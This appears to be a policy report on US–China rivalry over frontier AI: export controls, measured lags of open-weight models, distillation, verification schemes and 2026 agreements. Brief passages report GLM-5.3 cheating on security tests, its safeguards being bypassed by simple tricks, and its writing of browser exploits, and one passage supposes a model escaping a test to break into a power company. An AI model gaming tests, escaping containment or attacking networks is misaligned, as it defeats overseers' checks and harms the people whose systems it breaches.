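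One part of the proposal took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting anything on the draft list. Within a week, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish models and license them abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). On 4 November Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the limit of 2 trillion, so the interim rules did not stop China's best model from becoming available to everyone. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

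### Batteries, solar cells and rare earths

China had used the same list to protect other industries. In July 2025 it added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium. Foreigners can still buy as many Chinese batteries as they like, but they can't easily buy the knowledge of how to make them. In its translation of the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the revision as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

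The October draft treats solar power the same way. It would ban exports of technology for perovskite solar cells, a newer and potentially more efficient type in which the state newspaper Global Times says Chinese companies lead. In the newspaper's article *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, an unnamed solar executive said the strategy was to open up mature technologies fully while guarding advanced ones.

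With rare earths, China restricts the product too. These metals go into the magnets in electric motors and missiles, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to trade certain rare earths even between two other countries. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* notes that China had never applied its export controls outside its territory. The rule worked much like the American one on foreign-made chips. China would review applications connected with advanced chips and AI case by case, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and would in principle refuse applications for military uses.

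Beijing suspended these rules for a year that November as part of a trade truce with Washington. It was at least partly using them to bargain, as the theory of chokepoints predicts, because a government that only wanted to keep rare earths from foreign armies would not have paused them so readily. Beijing has tightened other controls, though. CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* describes a stricter system, introduced in June 2026, for reporting illegal exports of strategic minerals, and the addition of 14 EU organisations to China's control list.

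### Does China share because it is behind?

A simple explanation is that countries share technology when they are behind, because they have little to protect and need customers, and withhold it when they are ahead. China publishes its AI models but guards its battery methods, while the United States largely withholds its models. The analysts in the Global Times article similarly say that China needs the new controls to stop core technologies from leaking out, because it now exports its own technology after years of relying on imports.

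The alternative explanation is that China withholds whatever it considers strategic, whether or not it leads, and was slow to see open-weight models as strategic. Batteries can't settle the question because they are strategic and China is ahead, so both explanations predict restrictions. Testing them requires cases where their predictions differ.

| Technology | China's position | What China does | Which explanation it favours |
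|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Behind | Lets companies publish weights, after registration | Being behind |
| Battery and solar know-how | Ahead | Sells the products and restricts the know-how | Either |
| Design of advanced AI chips | Behind | Proposes to require a licence for the know-how | Strategic value |
| Traditional Chinese architecture | Ahead | Dropped its export controls in July 2025 | Strategic value |

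China may hold back technologies where it doesn't want foreign competition, whether or not it leads in them. Chip design is the best evidence for this. The October draft would restrict know-how for designing AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, although Nvidia's designs are better than anything China has. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* provides a contrasting example, traditional Chinese architecture. China is presumably well ahead in that field, but evidently decided that it could accept foreign competition.

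The Manus case adds less support for the alternative than it seems to. Meta was buying the whole company, so China would have given up an asset rather than shared it, and a state can refuse such a sale at any stage of a race.

The timing of the new controls also gives little indication of why Beijing acted, because several events in 2026 could have prompted it. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed, Mythos showed what a frontier model could do to a network, and Washington cut foreigners off. Chan quotes Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su, who reads the draft as a response to Western countries' own demands for control over key technologies.

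The simple explanation also treats companies' choices as their country's. Meta, an American company, published the weights of its Llama models when it was behind OpenAI, much as Chinese companies do now. Leading countries sometimes share their technology too. The Soviet Union was far ahead of China in the 1950s but still helped it work towards a nuclear bomb.

The evidence so far suggests that China guards know-how that could create competitors in industries it cares about, including some where it trails. It seems to have made an exception for open-weight models because publishing them benefits its companies and weakens American leverage. If that is right, the exception depends as much on the government's view of the risks as on China's rank in AI.

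Licensing decisions could provide a better test of whether China shares its models because it is behind. If Beijing refuses to let a company publish a model that is still months behind the best American ones, then being behind is not enough to make China share. Beijing might also approve the release of a Chinese model's weights after it takes first place, which would show that China doesn't withhold models just because it is ahead. Refusing to release a first-place model would prove little, because Beijing could be doing so either because China is ahead or because it now sees these models as strategic. Shortages of compute could soon widen the gap with American models again, which may provide another test. Beijing should then relax its controls if openness depends on being behind, but keep them if it has come to see the models as strategic.

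## Can a leading power keep frontier AI to itself?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5. Less than five months later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Britain's AI Security Institute judged about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5. If others can get a capability another way, a leading power that refuses to share it only delays them.

### Ways around a refusal

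The most obvious way for another country to get frontier AI is to build its own. A follower has an easier job than the leader had, because it knows the goal is reachable and can learn from published research and the leader's products. It still needs a lot of chips, money and skilled people, so for now this works mainly for China.

Other countries can then download what Chinese developers publish. After a while, users don't need a data centre to run a model of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that the best open models small enough for a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

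Smuggled chips and rented data centres give a follower compute, but it must still train its own model. A training run of 10^26 calculations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on Nvidia's H100s. If smugglers brought 10,000 such chips into China in 2024, the bottom of CNAS's range, and one company got them all, the run would take 290 days. With 300,000 chips it would take ten, so the estimates are too vague to show whether smuggling matters a lot or hardly at all. Rented chips are just as useful to the follower, but a data centre in Malaysia is easier to find than smuggled chips, and the US government can threaten to cut off its owner's future supplies.

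Stealing the weights could close the gap in a day, and it works even on models the leader has never released. But the thief gets a copy of one model, without the methods for building its successor, and needs chips to run it. If open-weight models would match the stolen one in six months anyway, the thief gains at most six months.

Researchers who move abroad take with them their knowledge of methods and of which experiments failed. China has restricted travel by some of its AI experts. The United States would find it harder to keep this knowledge in the country, because many researchers at its companies are foreign and forcing them out would send what they know elsewhere. In 1955 it deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who later led China's missile programme.

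### Learning from the leader's answers

Hosted access lets other developers acquire some of a leading model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers. The weaker model can learn from those answers how to break down a problem or check a result, skills the leader spent a lot of money teaching its own model. At an invented price of $30 per million words, a million answers of 2,000 words each would cost $60,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

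To distil a leader's model, a developer still needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it. The leader can make distillation harder by hiding its model's intermediate reasoning, limiting how much each customer can ask, and closing suspicious accounts. These defences don't always work, because the developer's requests can look like those of any busy customer, and the developer can spread them over thousands of accounts.

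A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, and that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A White House memorandum had said in April that distilled models can look comparable on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

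Lebovic is probably right that copying doesn't cap what a model can do, because a developer can add skills by other means. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the later GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A model can learn in such training from whether its attempt worked, so closing distillers' accounts would not have prevented the training.

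If distillation matters as much as the committee thinks, a crackdown should make Chinese models fall further behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap may reach nine months. It listed both the distillation crackdown and export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, so even if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which one caused it.

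### How many months behind?

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find how long ago a leading model first did as well as the follower's new one. The answer depends heavily on the test, as the results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 show. Z.ai released its weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, called it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from CAISI's British counterpart, tested the model's cyber skills, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compared scores on the Artificial Analysis index.

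| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two AISI results differ because short tasks and long attacks require different abilities. For the first result, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks. For the second, it built networks for them to break into. One network imitates a company with about 20 computers, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model may stall because it plans poorly or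 because it hacks poorly. The networks also had no active defenders.

CAISI combines many tests into one scale by estimating each model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models from any country were about three months behind closed ones in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Chinese models and open-weight models are overlapping but different groups. Alibaba, for example, keeps its best model closed.

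Open models have gained ground in cyber skills. AISI measured the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about five months after Mythos 5. AISI tested both on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither finished the hardest one. It concluded that the gap had broadly held. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights, which evidently wasn't enough to keep the model from being good at hacking.

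*How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 tests, finds that the gap between open models and the frontier was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Most of the later estimates put the gap between three and ten months.

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers release models every few months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure the lag in such cases. Suppose the leader's models scored 50 in January and 56 in May, and a follower's model scores 54 in August. The follower is seven months behind the January model and three months behind the May model. A straight line between the leader's two scores passes 54 in late March, which makes the lag a little over four months. The 3.4 months in the table come from the method that gives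 the shortest lag.

These methods usually measure the gap on the day of a release, when it is smallest. If a follower releases a model every four months and is four months behind at each release, it will be almost eight months behind just before the next one, provided the leader keeps improving.

Public tests also flatter followers. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A developer can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, but not on questions it has never seen. Easy tests hide differences too. CAISI's results show both problems:

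| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing bugs in well-known software | Yes | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7% | 80.1% |

Models had almost no room left to improve on the science questions, so headlines about the gap between countries are hard to interpret. Caixin Global (2026), for example, reported from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. Models can also get correct answers by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did so in some tests by the security company Irregular.

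A lag in months may also be a poor guide to how much better the leader's model is. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber. But Mythos Preview had come out during those four months, and it scored 57.2% on a test of building working attacks, against GLM-5.2's 21.4%. A sudden jump by the leader widens the difference in ability at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes. Epoch AI's figures also suggest that a lag in months can be misleading. It found open models 8 points behind on its index, and it estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months, not four.

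For some users, though, the gap is smaller than in CAISI's tests. CAISI switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability. Customers get the models with those safeguards on, so a weaker open-weight model that refuses less may help them more with network security.

### Last year's frontier gets cheap

Even if the lag stays at six months, far more people can soon afford each level of ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $100 now would cost about $7.70 in a year and about 60 cents in two.

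The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, perhaps because the first company to get there can charge extra until others catch up. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. At 5-fold, the $100 result would still cost $4 after two years. Both estimates are based on prices, which can fall because companies accept losses, and on test questions rather than whole jobs. A whole job also requires people to check the output, and their wages aren't falling at these rates.

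Falling costs weaken any restriction that works by keeping compute scarce. If better software accounted for all of the fall, a country with a thirteenth of the leader's chips could do as much of today's work next year as the leader does now. But some of the fall comes from better chips, which a country under export controls can't always buy. A country that isn't allowed to use a cheap American model can still use open-weight models, which are cheap too. AISI estimates that a long attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

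### Could the lead grow instead?

A leader might also pull away. On this argument, a company uses a new model internally before selling it, or never sells it. The model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, so the successor arrives sooner. While the model is unreleased, rivals can't query it to distil it and outside testers can't score it, so published estimates of the gap would understate the lead. With more chips than its rivals, the company can also run more copies of the model and more experiments at once.

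How much AI speeds up research depends on the work it can't yet do. Suppose AI makes half of the work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the rest. A project that took 100 days would then take 55, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. To get close to ten times, AI would have to speed up almost all of the work, including the time spent waiting for training runs to finish.

A follower that gets an equally good model six months later also gets the same help six months later. The lag stays at six months, but nearly twice as much progress now happens in each month, so the gap in ability almost doubles. The lag grows only if the follower can't use the help as well as the leader did, most likely because it has too few chips.

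The evidence that AI can take over research is still weak. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI research was "Not yet". In November it tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. These tests used public models, but the argument is mainly about the models that companies keep to themselves.

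The evidence on compute is stronger. Segal estimates that the United States had five times as much AI computing performance as China in May 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two data centres doesn't establish the gap between the two countries, but Epoch AI also expects export controls to limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up with Nvidia before 2030.

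Spending differs even more. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, although it has raised money from investors too. Z.ai still built a model that CAISI placed six months behind the American frontier.

Most measurements show Chinese developers' lag moving up and down within a range of a few months. This is some evidence against the view that the lead compounds, because if a huge advantage in money and chips were compounding, the lag should have been growing for years. There is also some evidence against the view that the lag will disappear, since Chinese developers have been close behind since early 2025 and have not caught up. Compounding could still begin once models do most of the research, and published tests might show it late.

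### What can a leader withhold, and for how long?

| Capability | How long the leader can withhold it |
|---|---|
| What an open-weight model already does | Not at all |
| What the leader's best public model does | Roughly four to ten months |
| What an unreleased model does | Longer, until a rival builds an equal or steals the weights |
| Running frontier models on a very large scale | Probably years, while advanced chips stay scarce |

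A tax office loses little if it gets a better model in autumn instead of spring. Months matter more in cyber operations, because a software flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it, and whoever has the better model can search for flaws first. An intelligence agency could use those months to break into a rival's networks and leave itself hidden ways back in. Some of these would survive after the rival had fixed the original flaws, so a short lead could give the agency access for years.

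Defenders can use a head start to find flaws before attackers do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. The head start lasted about five months, by which time GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, but simple tricks still got past them in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI, which found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many such bugs without these models, so the head start was worth less than the number of flaws suggests.

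Defenders also lose part of the head start if their fixes reach users slowly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its code, so a fix is visible before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 use such fixes to identify the flaws they repaired and write attacks on browsers that had not yet been updated. This worked against six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Once a victim opened a web page, the attacker could read files and steal passwords.

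An ally that gets a frontier model late may have little time to use it before another is released for anyone to download. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 by 10 September, about eight weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro became publicly downloadable.

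## Would a leading power hand control to a rival or an international body?

A government that expects to lose its lead in AI might try to trade it away while it is still worth something. It could offer a rival a share of future income from AI, or give an international body a say in what its companies train, in return for restraint. No leading power has ceded its lead in frontier AI this way. The biggest obstacle is that neither side can trust the other to keep its word once the balance of power changes.

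### A promise nobody can enforce

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why sensible governments can still fail to reach one. Sometimes they misjudge each other because each has a motive to bluff about its strength. In other cases, both can see a good settlement, but they also see that one of them will later be strong enough to break it. Better information doesn't solve this second problem, known as the commitment problem.

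Suppose advanced AI will be worth a combined 100 to two leading powers next year (the numbers here are invented). The leader, which is only slightly ahead, asks the follower not to race and promises it 30 next year, keeping 70. If the follower races anyway, the leader gets 60, the follower gets 20, and the other 20 is lost to duplicated work and accidents, so both prefer the deal.

By next year, though, the follower will be far behind because it stayed out of the race. If the leader then refuses to pay, the follower can do at most 5 worth of damage, perhaps by withholding minerals, so the leader has no reason to pay more than 5. The follower can foresee this, so it races, and each side ends up 10 worse off than under the deal.

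The deal could still work if the follower trusted the promise enough, but that requires a lot of trust. If the follower expects to get 30 with probability q and 5 otherwise, the promise is worth 5 + 25q, which is more than 20 only if q is above 60%. The follower may also be relying on a government that has not been elected yet to keep the promise.

The leader could pay in advance instead. Most of the money doesn't exist yet, so it would have to hand over technology and trust the recipient not to misuse it. Suppose it gives a friendly country its model weights and training methods, and gets help worth 15 units in return. If the recipient later turns hostile, the leader loses 60 units. It should share only if it thinks the chance of that is below 25%.

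With hosted access, the leader could end the service as soon as relations worsened and might lose only 6, so it would gain overall even from a deal with a country it fully expected to quarrel with. But the customer would bear all the risk, and a deal between governments that distrust each other has to protect both.

### Inspectors, with chips as the reward

In the 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to bombs. The new agency would promote research and access to AI while monitoring compliance with safety rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would support it by letting only states that follow the agency's rules import the most advanced AI chips. As in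 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries would accept limits in exchange for benefits.

Inspectors would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number, then add random audits and records of who holds each chip. They could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The inspectors would learn only whether the chip is in use, not the owner's secrets.

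The small number of AI suppliers helps. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers.

A leader that joined would keep its lead but lose much of its discretion. It would have to open its data centres to foreigners and let compliant countries buy chips. Washington, for example, could no longer add a licence requirement for chip exports to Singapore whenever it worried about smuggling.

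The agreement handles part of the commitment problem well. Chips go out of date within a few years, so the reward can be spread over several deliveries, and a country that breaks the rules loses the next one. But this mainly deters buyers from breaking the rules. If the United States broke them, someone would have to deny chips to the country whose companies design most of them. Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes the machines used to produce them, so in theory they could do it, but both rely on American protection.

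Chips may also be a poor reward for China, the country whose restraint matters most to Washington. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, even after Washington allowed sales. Bessent said this was because China is trying to build its own chips. If that effort succeeds, the agency will have nothing to offer China.

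Better software would make the inspectors' job harder too. Belfield concedes that the scheme becomes less attractive if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread training over many sites. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. In three years, a model that now takes 29,000 H100s running for 100 days would take about 1,100 for the same time. Inspectors can find a building with 29,000 chips fairly easily, but 1,100 would be harder to find because they fit in far more places.

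### A joint project with allies

Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. The joint project would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the companies' own projects. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or a large technology company.

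The United States would give up sole control of its next models, and American companies would give up their most valuable line of work. Partners could check compliance by posting their own staff on site. They would still need a way to check that no member was secretly running a better project, and a chip registry could also help with this.

British scientists worked at Los Alamos, but Congress still shut Britain out of the nuclear programme in 1946. A shared data centre in Virginia would likewise be subject to American law, whatever the partnership agreement said. Partners would be safer if they kept control of something essential. In the example above, the follower could do only 5 units of damage next year. An ally that makes irreplaceable chip machinery might be able to do 40, so the leader would have good reason to deliver the promised 30. The Netherlands makes such machinery and Spain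 doesn't, so they would have very different amounts of control even with equal votes. Middle powers could build a model without the United States, but then no leading power would be ceding control.

The project also does nothing to reassure China, which could reasonably see it as an American bid for dominance with more participants. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries for the last phase, and by then China would have had years to race the project, steal from it or sabotage it.

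### Rules built into the chip

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by Britain's research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) look for a promise that would hold even if the government changed. They propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed and block work that broke agreed rules.

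A rule might cap the size of a training run, or in principle reserve some of the chips' time for another country. Governments would also have to agree on how to change the rules. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring either unanimous consent, which gives every approver a veto, or a large majority. Updates could expire after a set time, returning the chips to a basic set of rules. The leader would give up full control over its own chips, and if changes required unanimous consent, a rival could block those the leader wanted.

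China and the United States could reasonably distrust locks designed by the other, since many people believe that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The two blocs could design the parts together and make everyone justify each choice. Or they could use two processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock itself if the outputs differ. The duplication might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the total, which is affordable. Each bloc could also build the sealed case for the other's chips, because it would then want the case to be hard to open. Building each other's processors wouldn't work, since a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

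Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slips n tampered chips into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table compares that chance with the time those chips would need for a training run of 10^26 calculations, assuming they are H100s.

| Tampered chips | Chance that the sample includes one | Time to train a 10^26 model |
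|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | About 7,900 years |
| 100 | 10% | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 99% | 19 months |
| 29,000 | Practically certain | 100 days |

Sampling is therefore very good at stopping a government from secretly training a large model on tampered chips, but nearly useless at stopping one from copying a finished model out of the system. Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device may be enough to copy a model. They add other safeguards, such as assigning devices to customers at random and relying on intelligence agencies to look for cheating.

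A larger weakness is that a government can build chips without the extra processor, or stockpile old ones. Aarne and Petrie assume that others would detect this and deter it by threatening to retaliate. But a leader that is far enough ahead may not care about retaliation, which is the commitment problem again. The hardware would still help, because a leader that wanted to break its promise would first need a large supply of unlocked chips. Building them takes time, which gives the follower a chance to react.

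None of this could happen quickly. The world's data centres are full of chips without such a device, so inspectors would have to register and monitor them until they became obsolete. A system that both blocs trusted would also need a new international body and years of engineering by people who distrust each other.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project before it produces AI powerful enough to dominate that state. It could start with spying, then covertly corrupt a training run, openly attack the data centre's computers, and finally bomb the building. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the leading powers are already in it. On this view, an American crash programme to build superintelligence,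 meaning AI far more capable than people, would provoke an attack that stopped it.

Deterrence of this kind works without trust or a treaty, but only if the rival can notice the project and stop it. Suppose a bid for dominance uses resources worth 20 and brings gains worth 100 if it succeeds. If the rival notices 95% of such bids and its sabotage works 90% of the time, the bid succeeds only 14.5% of the time and isn't worth trying. But if secrecy cuts the chance of being noticed to 50%, the bid succeeds 55% of the time and has an expected net gain of 35.

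Critics have focused on both conditions. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), contrast AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim's retaliation would be devastating. AI improves gradually, so it is unclear when a rival should strike, and a strike might only delay the project. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. A satellite can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, but the picture won't show whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering users' everyday questions.

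These are serious objections to relying on sabotage to keep the peace, but they give less reason to doubt that states will try it. A government that feared for its survival might attack on poor evidence, and the leading power has to plan for that.

The threat mostly gives a leader reason to hide its work. It can keep its best model unreleased, disguise training as ordinary business and harden its networks. Where it can't hide, it has reason to slow down, or at least to show the rival that it isn't making a bid for dominance. Inspections could show that, but they would also reveal targets to the rival. The strategy gives no general reason to share models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to guard weights and track chips so that terrorists and rogue states can't get them.

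The threat of sabotage could still make a promise to share more believable. The follower in the first example raced because it would be unable to hurt the leader later. If it could still disable the leader's data centres next year, causing 30 worth of damage, the leader would have reason to hand over the 30. This works only while the follower keeps that ability, and a leader with much better AI might learn to block the attacks. A follower that expects this has a motive to attack early.

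### What governments agreed to in 2026

The United States began the year opposed to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation to the AI summit in Delhi in February, said there that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

Other governments called for control of frontier AI in September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reports of serious incidents. It also calls on members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. It says this should be done without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

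Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed the call for control over frontier AI, as did the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. So the call came from countries that had no control over frontier AI to give up. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it, and two months later they also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which does not create an institution to control frontier AI. They may well want both the institution and the declaration, but only the declaration was available.

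Three of the missing governments, Britain, France and Japan, joined a narrower text in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but neither leading power signed. The companies promised to support independent testing where appropriate, and to have ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training. That commitment is useful, but it leaves the companies in control of the shutdown. Oversight stays with national authorities, and the declaration includes only a promise to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

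Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and afterwards the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one still uses "AI".

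Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but reported that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

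That view seems right, and Fearon's distinction helps explain why these talks were possible. A hotline deals with misjudgement. If an American model escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese power company, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. Both sides gain from that call without having to trust the other's promises about next year. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

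Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the new agreement will work.

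An agreement to keep a human involved is also easy to satisfy. One officer working for 24 hours without a break could have approved the 1,000 targets that Maven helped select in Iran by spending about 86 seconds on each, and a human would have been involved every time. Neither side can check how long the other's officers take. The agreement also doesn't require either side to give up models, chips or any of its lead, which is probably why they could agree.

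The rivalry over the technology itself continued, with new American chip rules that same week. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called American AI companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and denied that the competition would affect the military understanding.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. Any agreement would have to outlast the people who negotiate it. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

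## How can countries without frontier AI secure access to it?

Most governments can't wait for the US and China to agree on shared control, because their banks, hospitals and armed forces are choosing AI systems now. They can rent foreign models, keep a reserve, build AI systems with other countries, or offer a leading power something it needs in exchange for access.

In an essay on importing AI, Leicht describes three levels of risk. At the mildest, a supplier raises its prices or keeps its best version for other customers. At the second, it runs short of computing power and prioritizes its own training runs or its home market. Countries can't stockpile AI as they do oil, so a shortage harms them immediately. At the most severe, the supplier cuts the customer off. A remedy for one of these risks may not address the others.

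| Strategy | Cost | Time | Capability gained | What is left after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several foreign providers | Low at first, then steady fees | Months | The best public models | Little, if all the providers answer to the same government |
| Foreign models hosted on home soil | Billions for a large site | A few years | The same models, with reserved capacity | The chips and the building |
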